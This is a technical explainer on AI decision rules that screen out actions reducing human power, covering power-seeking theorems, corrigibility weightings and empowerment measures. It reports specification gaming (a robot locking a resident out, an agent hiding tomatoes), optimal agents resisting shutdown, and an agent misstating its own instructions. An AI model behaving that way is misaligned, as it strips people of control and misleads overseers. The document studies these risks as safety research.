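# Decision rules that screen out actions reducing human power before optimising

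## Why an agent might check for lost human power before it optimises

A decision rule is the procedure an artificial agent uses to choose among its available actions. Under the standard rule, the agent predicts the outcome of each action, scores the outcomes and takes the action with the highest score. Under a more cautious family of rules, the agent first discards any action that it predicts will reduce human power too much, then chooses the highest-scoring action from those that remain. Human power here means how wide a range of possible goals a person can attain, whichever of them the person turns out to have. These rules respond to a long-standing worry in AI safety research about objectives that are nearly right.

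### A robot, a resident and a floor

Suppose a household robot's job is to keep a living-room floor clear. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means whether the floor is clear and whether the resident can get in. The robot's *actions* are to tidy, wait or lock the door. A *policy* specifies which action the robot takes in each state. The robot's *world model* gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. According to this model, the floor stays clear in 70% of hours if the robot keeps tidying while the resident comes and goes, and in every hour if it locks her out.

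The robot also needs a way to compare futures, so its designers give it a *reward* of 1 for every hour the floor is clear and 0 for every other hour. They add a *discount factor*, $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward one hour away counts 0.9 and a reward two hours away counts 0.81. The *expected value* of a policy is the discounted sum of its rewards, averaged over everything that might happen. Locking the door has an expected value of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and tidying has an expected value of $0.7 \times 10 = 7$, so a robot that maximises expected value locks the door.

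The designers wanted a clear floor for someone to use but specified only the clear floor, so nothing has malfunctioned. Trained systems do fail in this way, though so far mostly in small settings. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. He also retells Stuart Russell's thought experiment in which a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives every living person tumours because that is the quickest way to run the trials.

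Power is a special concern because control over a situation helps with nearly any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea into the *instrumental convergence thesis*: some means raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. The standard example is staying switched on, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) repeats Russell's line, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Money, tools and influence over other agents are further examples.

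### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this intuition into mathematics. They work with Markov decision processes, which have the ingredients of the robot example (states, actions, transition probabilities) in finite number. They then ask how well an agent could do from a given state $s$ if nobody knew which reward function $R$ it would have:

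$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb E_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the value of the best policy for $R$ starting from $s$, and $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front turns the remaining sum into something like an average per step. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has power 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one other state and stay there has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. This formula measures the machine's power, so human power needs a separate measure.

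The central proof works by swapping rewards. An agent chooses between two branches, and the right branch contains a copy of everything on the left plus further options. If a reward function favours left, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies produces one that favours right. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and the extra options can only add to the number that favour right. Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour the branch with more options, meaning that among all the ways of shuffling the same rewards over the states, at least as many favour that branch as favour the other.

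A related result covers shutdown for agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever. Suppose it could instead settle in either of two working states, and each of the three states has a different reward. Shutdown is best only if it has the highest reward, which is true in two of the six ways to assign the rewards. With a thousand states to settle in, shutdown is best in one case in a thousand. Turner and colleagues apply the result to Pac-Man with the usual score removed. Dying leads to a single frozen screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other endings, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

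Leading to a state of higher power does not, by definition, make an action more likely to be optimal. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), contains a small environment in which one action leads to a state of power 3/4 and another to a state of power 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability only 1/3. This can happen because power averages how well the agent does across reward functions, while the probability of being optimal depends only on which action is best under each one.

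Turner and colleagues' result assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy in a finite environment with the required symmetry. They concede that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal, that most real tasks hide part of the state, and that irregular randomness can break the symmetry. They also note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function rather than picking blindly among its shuffled versions. They conjecture that optimal agents with long horizons would gather resources at others' expense, but say they do not yet formally understand when or why a power-seeking policy takes power from anyone else.

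Critics have questioned whether results about optimal policies apply to trained ones. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), which is sympathetic to the theorems, it remains an open empirical question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable, and Turner himself has argued that reward is not what trained policies optimise. Thorstad objects that even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it does not follow that the agent will pursue power, still less that it will do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He remarks that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he has other values too. He also put Russell's cancer scenario to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected the tumour plan on moral grounds. A chat model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak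 evidence of what an agent does in the middle of a long task, but Thorstad's logical objection does not depend on it.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two camps. He drops the discounted rewards, keeps the assumption that the agent maximises expected utility, and compares options by the probability distributions over outcomes that each leaves within reach. If one option leaves open everything that another does and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is strictly more likely to take it. If that option expands the range in every direction, the agent takes it almost surely, even at a small enough risk of a bad outcome. But most real choices remove some possibilities and add others, and such options often can't be ranked by power at all. Tarsney expects the idea to be more predictive for agents that have a good chance of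 gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

The case for checking actions in advance can survive most of this criticism because it requires much less than the argument for catastrophe does. It requires only that some capable agents will sometimes find it useful to take control away from people, as the robot with the key does. Penalising this behaviour whenever it appears may not train it away. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* explains that seeking power often leads to results that earn reward, so feedback on the visible cases could end up rewarding the cases that overseers miss. A check on predicted consequences doesn't depend on an overseer noticing the behaviour, although it is only as good as the prediction.

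### Control that people give away

The problems described so far come from a faulty objective, but Mitelut and colleagues argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that people can lose control of their future even to systems that do exactly what people intend. They consider systems that are truthful, have perfect information about human values and do not seek power. They argue that human intentions are not fixed, because a system that helps someone choose also affects what that person later wants, and then serves those altered wants.

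A simulation illustrates this. Human-like agents choose repeatedly among four actions that pay off with different probabilities but are equally good in the long run. The actions' values drift at random. An AI works out which action is currently best and nudges its value upwards, with 1/200 of the force of the random fluctuations. Over an episode of 10,000 steps, the agents' choices narrow to a single action. Freezing the AI's knowledge at the agents' original values, a remedy others have proposed for polarising recommender systems, gives similar results.

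So slight a push can decide the outcome because it always acts in the same direction. By a rough calculation, 10,000 nudges add up to the length of 50 random steps, while 10,000 independent random steps mostly cancel and leave a typical net drift of about 100 steps, which is similar in size. Still, Mitelut and colleagues built the AI's influence over values into the model, so the simulation shows a possible mechanism but not how fast it works on real people. Perhaps the most telling result is that total reward went up. The simulated people were better off by any measure of satisfaction, and only a count of the options still open to them would have shown a loss.

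One objection is that people may choose to delegate. They often wisely hand decisions to accountants and thermostats. If the resident lets the robot run her diary and can take the diary back whenever she likes, the range of goals she can attain has not shrunk, and may well have grown. A measure of human power can distinguish this from a handover that she cannot undo. It is harder to decide what to do when a person knowingly wants a permanent handover. A rule that forbids it overrides her wish in order to preserve her options. Defenders of the rule can answer that the system may have caused her wish, which is sometimes right but suits their case whether or not it is true. Mitelut and colleagues go further than they need to here. They would remove live human feedback from safety evaluation as far as possible and give the job to the AI systems, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of keeping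 people in charge.

A reader of the earlier summary objected that wanting several good options to choose from is itself a human value, so an AI that learns human values will learn that one too. The reply was that agency needs priority over other values, and probably a place outside the usual optimisation, because human values are flexible and biology sets no hard limit on how far they can shift. The summary had called the loss of control guaranteed. *Position* (2024), the version published at a machine-learning conference, is more guarded, stating that preserving agency "may be a more robust standard" than intent and may need separate treatment.

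### A check on power, made first

Suppose the robot's designers keep the single score and subtract 2 points for any plan that shuts the resident out. Locking the door still beats tidying, 8 to 7. With a 4-point penalty it loses, 6 to 7. But if the resident becomes untidier and tidying keeps the floor clear only half the time, the value of tidying falls to 5 and locking the door wins again, 6 to 5. The right penalty depends on how much the robot could gain on the rest of its objective by shutting the resident out, which the designers cannot know in advance for every situation. Ruling out the lock before comparing any scores removes that dependence. Formally, this is just an unlimited penalty that starts at a threshold, so the choice of threshold matters a great deal.

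The rule examined from here on has three stages. First, the *screen* uses the world model to predict how each candidate action would affect human power, and discards those whose predicted loss, or chance of a loss, exceeds a *pass mark*. The *evaluation stage* then scores the remaining actions by whatever objective the agent has. Finally, a *choice rule* uses the scores to pick an action, usually by a random draw that favours those with better scores.

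An agent can check for lost power without knowing what people value. A robot can see that a locked living room reduces the resident's power, because she can no longer play the piano there, have friends round or sleep on the sofa, whichever of these she might turn out to want. To find out whether the locked room goes against her values, the robot would have to know what she wants the room for, and she may not know that yet herself. Heitzig and Potham (2026) make this case in general terms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They contrast their approach with *assistance games*, in which an AI is uncertain about a person's utility function and learns it through interaction. Assistance games require a true utility function that can be identified from observation, but people's goals change and their behaviour does not uniquely identify those goals.

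Heitzig and Potham's own method forms no beliefs about anyone's actual goals, but it needs a set of *possible* goals, a model of how people would behave under each goal, and a structural model of what leads to what. They suggest drawing the possible goals from the general picture of human goals that large language models already encode, so the system would not need data about particular individuals. If the model of how people act on their goals is poor, the system will misjudge their power. A drawback of ignoring actual goals is that locking the door counts as a loss even for a resident who never enters the room.

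Heitzig and Potham mainly use their measure as a goal rather than a screen. They want an AI to *softly maximise* human power, which means leaning towards actions that raise it, and their working hypothesis is that this alone could make a system both safe and useful. With a screen, the measure doesn't have to make the system useful, because the ordinary objective can do that in the evaluation stage. Their earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), lists unwelcome incentives that a maximising agent might have, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to let anyone pause or destroy it. A screen removes one source of such incentives because it doesn't reward the agent for raising human power. However, an agent with a screen could still treat its own shutdown as a loss to the people it serves, depending on the situation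 with which it compares the outcome.

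## The three stages as an algorithm

One published design has all three stages, but it is only an outline of a few lines in an online comment. Jobst Heitzig posted it in April 2026 under *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought. The essay argues that AI systems should sometimes act to benefit people other than their users. Heitzig broadly agreed and asked how anyone could guarantee that such a system would not disempower people.

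He proposes an agent built from separate components. A perception component turns raw data into a description of the current state. A trained world model predicts what would happen if the agent took a given action, and what people would do if they had particular goals. Evaluation components, some of them also trained, rate states or actions on criteria such as harmlessness, honesty and legality. A decision algorithm then finds the actions that are "safe enough", those with at most a small probability of reducing total human power. It combines each one's ratings into a single score and picks an action at random, favouring higher scores, using a softmax rule.

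Heitzig wants programmers to write the decision algorithm by hand. He had tried giving an agent that ran on Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 a long prompt with his formulas for human power and the instruction "to increase (not to maximize!)" it. He reports that the agent reasons very well about its purpose but often leaves out the words in brackets and tells people that it tries to maximise human empowerment. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one agent observed by its maker, but it illustrates the risk of relying on a prompt. *Aspiration-Based Non-Maximizing AI Agent Designs* argues more generally that hard-coding lets designers know the principles behind the agent's choices in advance and verify their properties, ideally by proof. According to the Future of Life Institute's profile, *Jobst Heitzig*, he turned to human power after exploring "multi-criterion satisficing",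 in which an agent looks for options that are good enough on several criteria.

Hard-coding protects less than it may seem to. An auditor could check the lines of code that compare a predicted loss with the pass mark, but the prediction comes from a trained world model, and the ratings may come from a trained network. Heitzig also concedes that agents built this way are not yet as useful or impressive as agents that learn the whole task.

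Nobody appears to have tested the three stages together. Heitzig's comment reports no implementation. In one sentence of their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could optimise some other quantity, provided that long-term human power never decreases, or never falls below its starting level. They warn that this might leave the agent with no permissible course of action, and they leave experiments to a companion paper. Other researchers have tested parts of the rule and some similar rules.

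### From a list of candidates to one action

The steps below follow Heitzig's outline but add a way to list candidates and a default for when none of them passes, both of which any working version would need.

1. List the candidate actions.
2. For each candidate $a$, use a coarse world model to predict $D(a)$, the human power lost compared with a chosen baseline. A coarse world model merges many detailed states or actions into a few, which makes prediction cheaper.
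3. Discard every candidate whose predicted loss $D(a)$ exceeds the pass mark $\tau$. In Heitzig's version, the agent discards a candidate if the *probability* of a loss is too high.
4. If no candidate is left, take a default action that the designers chose beforehand, such as doing nothing.
5. Give each remaining candidate a score $S(a)$.
6. Draw one of them at random and carry it out. Under the softmax rule, each candidate has the probability

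$$\pi(a)=\frac{e^{\beta S(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta S(b)}}$$

The sum runs over the candidates that passed, and the *strength* $\beta$ sets how heavily the draw favours high scores. After the action, the agent observes the new state and starts again from step 1.

The outcome depends on which actions the first step proposes. Some robots already use a similar procedure, which *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calls candidate-action filtering. In Generative Predictive Control, a policy that has learned from demonstrations proposes short sequences of movements. A separately trained video model predicts how each would turn out and reranks them by how feasible they look. The survey's main reservation is that such a filter "can only improve the actions it receives". Similarly, if an agent doesn't propose asking a person first, the screen can't add that option. The survey also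 points out that filtering is reliable only if the world model's scores track what happens on the real robot.

*Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) describes a more similar procedure, though it deals with social outcomes instead of human power. Its agent lists candidate actions, predicts how others would respond, and narrows the list to an eligible set. A language model then receives each candidate's expected outcomes and the two most probable responses to it, and selects one eligible candidate with its randomness turned off. Two details of this design would suit a power screen. The environment executes an exact copy of the selected candidate, so the language model cannot reword an action after the check. And if two attempts at a selection fail, the run ends in an explicit failure instead of silently substituting another action.

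The same work describes a weakness it calls *continuation mismatch*. The predictions assume that the agent will behave in its ordinary way after the current action, but it will actually repeat the selection procedure at every later turn. A power screen that predicts this way could overstate a loss of power, because the agent would later refuse some of the harmful follow-up actions. It could also understate a loss, if people come to rely on help that the screen will later block.

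### A purchasing agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy components, and the manager in charge has 3 bits of power. Each bit doubles the number of goals a person can attain, so the manager can reliably attain any one of eight goals. The agent has four candidate actions.

| Action | Value to the company | Manager's power lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 bits |
| Ask the manager first | 5 | 0 bits |
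| Sign a flexible contract | 6 | 0 bits |
| Sign a ten-year exclusive contract | 10 | 2 bits |

The exclusive contract is the most valuable, but it would leave the manager with 1 bit. Her options for the company's supply of components, which might include changing supplier or redesigning the product, would fall from eight to two.

With a pass mark of 0.5 bits, the screen discards the exclusive contract and keeps the other three actions. A softmax rule with strength 1 gives waiting a weight of $e^0 = 1$, asking first a weight of $e^5 \approx 148$ and signing the flexible contract a weight of $e^6 \approx 403$, for a total of about 553. The agent therefore signs the flexible contract with probability 73%, asks first with probability 27% and waits with probability 0.2%. Without the screen, the exclusive contract would have had a weight of $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$, and the agent would have signed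 it with probability 97.6%.

### Charging for lost power

With a penalty like the one considered for the household robot, the agent scores each action as $V(a) - wD(a)$, where $V(a)$ is the action's value to the company and $w$ is the penalty per bit. The exclusive contract scores $10 - 2w$ and the flexible one scores 6, so an agent that picks the highest score signs the exclusive contract whenever $w$ is below 2.

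A penalty is less reliable at preventing an action when the choice is drawn at random. At a weight of 3, the exclusive contract scores 4, which is worse than asking first, but a softmax rule of strength 1 would still choose it about 9% of the time. A weight of 5 lowers that to 0.2%, the same probability as waiting. No finite weight lowers it to zero, whereas the screen does.

Penalties on power do have experimental support, though for a different kind of power. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of artificial agents to keep their members from depending too much on one another. They measure how much agent $j$ could hurt agent $i$ by misbehaving for a single step:

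$$\text{power}(i,j\mid s)=Q_i(s,\text{usual})-\min_{a_j}Q_i(s,a_j)$$

Here $Q_i(s,\text{usual})$ is the total reward that $i$ can expect from state $s$ onwards if $j$ acts as usual, and $Q_i(s,a_j)$ is the total $i$ can expect if $j$ takes action $a_j$ for one step and then acts as usual. Each agent maximises the sum, over all steps, of its task reward minus $\lambda$ times the power that others hold over it.

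A one-step game shows how the weight $\lambda$ works. A player can choose X, which yields 3, or 0 if the other player sabotages it, or Y, which always yields 2. Choosing X gives the other player 3 units of power, so its penalised value is $3 - 3\lambda$, and Y becomes the better choice once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/3. This penalised value is also the average payoff of X if the other player commits sabotage with probability $\lambda$. Li and Dennis extend this correspondence to longer games and use it to prove that there is always a set of policies in which every agent makes the best trade-off given what the others do. In their setting, designers can choose the weight by asking how likely a teammate is to turn hostile. It is hard to think of a similar question for setting the weight on a manager's lost options.

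They compared two training methods. *Sample Based Power Regularization* (SBPR) makes a teammate act maliciously on a random fraction of training steps, so that the learner experiences the danger. *Power Regularization via Intrinsic Motivation* (PRIM) calculates the teammate's power at every step and subtracts the penalty directly. To do this, PRIM has to reset a simulator and try the teammate's other possible actions, so it needs a model of consequences, as the screen does.

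The main tests used a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Two agents make soups. Each has a distant private pot, and they share a closer one. If one agent uses the shared pot and the other uses its private pot, they finish nine soups, but the second agent could ruin the first one's soup by adding a wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they finish eight. If they form an assembly line at the shared pot, they finish seven. In a second version, called Explosion, the ingredients are chemicals, and a wrong mixture carries a penalty of 100,000 points. Li and Dennis set $\lambda$ to 0.25 in the first version and 0.0001 in the second. The results below are averages over five training runs.

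| Version and training | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup, task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| Soup, SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| Soup, PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosion, task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| Explosion, SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| Explosion, PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

In the soup version, both methods reduced the task reward by about a tenth, roughly the difference between nine soups and eight, and cut power by 45% to 65%. In the Explosion version, only PRIM avoided the danger without losing much more of the task reward. SBPR's learner meets a malicious action in one step in 10,000, or about once in 95 games. This is too rare to learn from steadily, and its results depended heavily on how the researchers tuned the training. When they replaced its learned saboteur with a fixed one, power stayed low but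 the task reward fell to 65.5.

Even PRIM's success in the Explosion version depended on a suitable penalty weight. At the weight Li and Dennis chose, the two agents trained only for task reward would have received average penalties of 14 and 24 points, more than the 10 or so points lost by choosing the safer arrangement. At a tenth of that weight, the average penalties would have been between 1 and 3 points, and the risky arrangement would have scored higher. The researchers knew the size of the explosion because they had written it into the game.

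They apply the penalty in every state the agents might reach, including states that arise only after something has gone wrong. If an agent considered power only from the starting state, it would lose its reason for caution after a teammate's first act of sabotage and go back to relying on that teammate. A screen avoids the same problem if it runs again before every action.

### Ranking the objectives strictly

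A third approach compares actions on power first and uses their value only to break ties. Mathematicians call this a *lexicographic* order, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their first letter, then their second. In the purchasing example, three actions tie with no loss of power, and the flexible contract ranks first because it has the highest value of the three.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds such a ranking out of a weighted sum. An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The agent in Nayebi's basic model plays a single round in which it can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a person decides whether to allow it. It may also send messages, and neither side sees the whole situation. The agent maximises the sum of $\alpha_i U_i$ over five terms, listed here from the largest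 weight to the smallest:

- $U_1$, deference, is $+1$ if the agent waits for the person and $-1$ if it acts or switches itself off.
- $U_2$, switch access, is zero if the action leaves the predicted chance that the off switch works unchanged, and negative otherwise.
- $U_3$, truthfulness, is $+1$ if all the agent's messages are true and $-1$ if any is false.
- $U_4$, caution, runs from 0 down to $-1$ as the action changes the expected values of a set of side objectives, compared with doing nothing.
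- $U_5$, usefulness, is the ordinary task value, which lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The weights must also satisfy three inequalities:

$$\alpha_1>\alpha_3+\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_3>\tfrac12\alpha_4+B\alpha_5,\qquad \alpha_4>\frac{2B}{|c_{\min}|}\,\alpha_5$$

The first inequality is easier to read with both sides doubled. An agent that fails to wait drops from $+1$ to $-1$ on deference and loses $2\alpha_1$. It could gain at most $2\alpha_3$ on truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ on caution and $2B\alpha_5$ on the task, and the inequality makes the loss larger than these gains combined. The second inequality does the same for lying. The third ensures that no task gain can outweigh a breach of caution, provided that every breach lowers that term by at least $|c_{\min}|$. With $B = 1$ and $|c_{\min}| = 0.1$, for example, weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 are enough.

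Nayebi proves that an agent with such weights always waits when it can, keeps the off switch working, tells the truth, avoids side effects, and only then maximises task value. A purchasing agent with these weights would ask the manager before signing even the flexible contract, because signing without waiting would lower its score on the first term. None of the five terms measures human power in general, though the second protects an important part of it.

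A further theorem bounds the chance of a violation when the agent makes mistakes. The chance is at most $C\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall of the agent's planning plus four times the largest error in its learned total score, and $C$ depends on by how much the weights satisfy the inequalities. The weights in the example only just satisfy them, and $C$ is about 11. The total score can vary by more than 150 points, but an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would allow violations in up to 11% of cases. Raising the higher weights widens the margins but also magnifies any error in the terms they multiply. Nayebi also claims a version of the guarantee for agents that act over many steps and create other agents. However, if an adversary can modify the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the modified agent will ever violate corrigibility.

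Nayebi argues for separate terms partly because of a proof that no single stream of reward can make an agent corrigible in every environment. The proof concerns environments with an off action, a way for the agent to tamper with its own reward, and catastrophes that the reward mistakenly favours. But the five terms are still added into one sum, so the protection has to come from what the terms reward and from the gaps between their weights.

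The construction is therefore still a penalty, with weights large enough to prevent any trade-off. It works because task value has a ceiling and breaches of caution have a minimum size, but losses of human power may have no minimum. When $B = 1$, the weight on power must be more than 2,000 times the weight on the task for a loss of 0.001 bits to outweigh any task gain. If losses can be arbitrarily small, no finite weight is enough.

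A strict ranking also lets later criteria affect the choice only when options tie exactly on earlier ones, which is rare in practice. Suppose the world model estimates the loss of power at 0.02 bits for the flexible contract, 0.01 bits for asking and zero for waiting. These differences may be just noise, yet the agent will wait, possibly forever. Designers could make it ignore differences below half a bit, but that tolerance would work much like a pass mark.

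### What a fixed pass mark costs

The three approaches give the same result in the original purchasing example, at least if the penalty's weight is above 2, but they give different results when the offers change. In the table below, the penalty has a weight of 3 and, for simplicity, each agent takes its top-ranked action without a random draw.

| Change to the offers | Screen at 0.5 bits | Penalty | Strict ranking |
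|---|---|---|---|
| None | Flexible | Flexible | Flexible |
| The exclusive contract is worth 20 | Flexible | Exclusive | Flexible |
| A new contract is worth 100 and costs 0.51 bits | Flexible | New contract | Flexible |
| A new contract is worth 7 and costs 0.45 bits | New contract | Flexible | Flexible |

The third row is awkward for a screen. A loss of exactly 0.5 bits would leave the manager with the equivalent of 5.66 attainable goals, and a loss of 0.51 bits leaves her with 5.62. She would hardly notice the difference, yet the company forgoes a contract worth more than sixteen times as much as the flexible one. The agent would turn the contract down even if it were worth a million. A sensible manager would want to make an exception.

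The defence of the screen is that the contract's value of 100 is only a prediction. If a supplier has exaggerated, or a flaw in the evaluation stage inflates the score of this kind of contract, an agent with a penalty will give away the manager's options for a benefit that doesn't exist. An agent with a screen makes that mistake only if it also underestimates the loss of power. This is a good reason to accept some bad refusals when the possible losses are large and permanent. It is a much weaker reason when the loss is 0.51 bits and the manager could reverse it next month, but a screen based only on the size of the loss treats both cases the same way.

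The last row shows the opposite fault. Losses below the pass mark carry no penalty, so the agent gives up 0.45 bits of the manager's power for one extra unit of value. Several such contracts in a row could take most of her 3 bits, unless the agent measures each loss from a baseline that doesn't fall as her power does. Designers could reduce the problem by keeping the screen and also penalising smaller losses in the evaluation stage. With a penalty weight of 3, the new contract would score 5.65 and the agent would choose the flexible one again.

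A screen can also fail to choose the least bad option. If the only supplier is about to close, every action may reduce the manager's power, the best by 1 bit and waiting by 2 bits. A strict ranking would pick the action that loses 1 bit. The screen discards them all, and if the default is to wait, the manager loses 2 bits.

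## How much one person can bring about

To apply its screen, the purchasing agent needed to know that the manager had 3 bits of power and that the exclusive contract would take away 2. The example supplied those numbers, but a working agent would have to calculate them from its world model. Researchers have proposed two main measures. One measures how much a person's actions can change what happens, and the other measures how likely the person would be to attain each of many possible goals. They sometimes rank the same two situations in opposite orders.

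### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of influence called *empowerment*. They wanted a quantity worth having for an animal, a person or a robot, whatever it needed to do next. Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) quotes some of their examples: sugar gives a bacterium time to reach more places where it can reproduce, and money gives a person more opportunities.

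The measure treats an action $A$ as a message and the later state of the world $S'$ as what arrives at the other end:

$$\text{empowerment}=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S')-H(S'\mid A)\big]$$

$H(S')$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about the later state for an observer who doesn't know which action the person took. $H(S'\mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. The difference is how much information the action carries into the later state. It depends on how often the person takes each action, $p(a)$, and empowerment is its largest value over all choices of $p(a)$. Engineers call this maximum the *capacity* of a channel.

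Suppose a woman can order tea, coffee, juice or water and always gets what she orders. If she orders each a quarter of the time, an observer has 2 bits of uncertainty about which drink she will get, and hearing her order removes all of it. No other mix of orders gives a larger reduction, so her empowerment is 2 bits. If half of all orders fail and nothing arrives, her empowerment falls to 1 bit, because her choice affects the outcome only half the time. If she gets water whatever she orders, her empowerment is zero.

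When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach, as *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) points out. An agent that can wait or step in four directions on a large open grid can reach 5 squares in one move and 13 in two, which gives 2.3 and 3.7 bits. In a corner it can reach only 3 and 6, which gives 1.6 and 2.6 bits. Cannell reports that simulated agents that maximise approximations of their own empowerment do move to the centres of rooms, and also use keys and escape predators.

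Empowerment counts every difference a person can make, including differences that nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) contains an extreme case. A person has four possible goals and three moves. One robot blocks all four goals but leaves her a board of seven switches. With each move she can flip one switch or leave the board alone, so she has $8^3 = 512$ possible histories and 9 bits of empowerment. Another robot freezes the board and lets her attain any of the goals. She can then go to one of four goals at one of three times, or stay where she is, so she has 13 possible histories and 3.7 bits. A screen that measured empowerment would allow the second robot to be replaced by the first, because her empowerment would rise by 5.3 bits even though she could no longer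 attain any of her goals.

According to the paper, the language model Claude drafted its text and carried out its derivations, but this example is small enough to check by hand. The paper also reports a simulation of 50,000 random situations in which every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches. Rankings by empowerment and by goal attainment still agreed on only about 79% of pairs of situations, where chance would give 50%.

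### The chance of attaining a goal

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead. They define a goal $g$ as a set of states, namely all those in which the person has what she wants. Her *capability* $C_g(s)$ in state $s$ is then:

$$C_g(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a final state outside } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[C_g(s')\big] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

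The last line averages over the possible next states $s'$ and multiplies by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. This makes $C_g$ the probability that she reaches the goal, with later success counting for less.

Suppose the resident from the robot example wants a friend to visit. The friend would accept within the hour with probability 0.8, and then arrive an hour later with probability 0.9. The calculation runs backwards from the goal. Once the friend is in the room, capability is 1. Just after the friend accepts, it is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, where one 0.9 is the discount and the other is the probability of arriving. At the start it is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.81 \approx 0.58$.

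These probabilities assume that the resident tries to have her friend round. For each possible goal, the agent calculates the probability using a model of what she would do if she had that goal. The agent's planned behaviour stays the same across goals, except that it can respond to what she does, for instance by unlocking the door when she asks. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain that the formula also covers goals about a whole course of events, such as never entering a room or eating an apple after finishing a coffee, if each state includes a record of how it came about.

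Heitzig and Potham derive part of this formula from six axioms. Capability must depend only on the probabilities of the different courses of events. It must be 0 exactly when the goal is out of reach, and 1 when the person has attained the goal and lower otherwise. Before she attains it, her capability must depend only on the capabilities she might have in the next state, and rise continuously as they improve. Finally, if two situations share a possible next state with the same probability, changing how good that state is must not change which situation is better.

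These are close to the axioms behind expected utility theory, and a classical theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern gives a similar result. Capability must be an average of next-step capabilities, though one function may stretch the values before averaging and another may stretch the result. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest option and leave the values alone, then multiply by $\gamma$. They describe this as a pragmatic choice, but it affects the results. The axioms would also allow the agent to square the capabilities before averaging them and take the square root afterwards, and an even chance of success would then count as about 0.71 instead of 0.5.

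### Adding up the goals

A person's power $I$ combines her capabilities for all the goals in a list $G$:

$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g\in G}C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters, and Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. With that value, four goals that she can certainly attain give $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, the same as the four drinks. If she can attain each of the four goals only with probability one half, each contributes a quarter, for a total of 1, which gives $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. The table leaves out discounting.

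| Goals within reach | $\zeta = 1$ | $\zeta = 2$ | $\zeta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 certain | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 certain | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 4 at probability ½ | 1 bit | 0 bits | −1 bit |
| 16 at probability ½ | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Seven further axioms lead to this formula. The first four require that it not matter which goal is which, that power rise continuously with every capability, that goals with equal capability in two situations not affect which situation is better, and that adding an unattainable goal change nothing. Under these four, the agent must transform each capability separately, add the results and then transform the sum.

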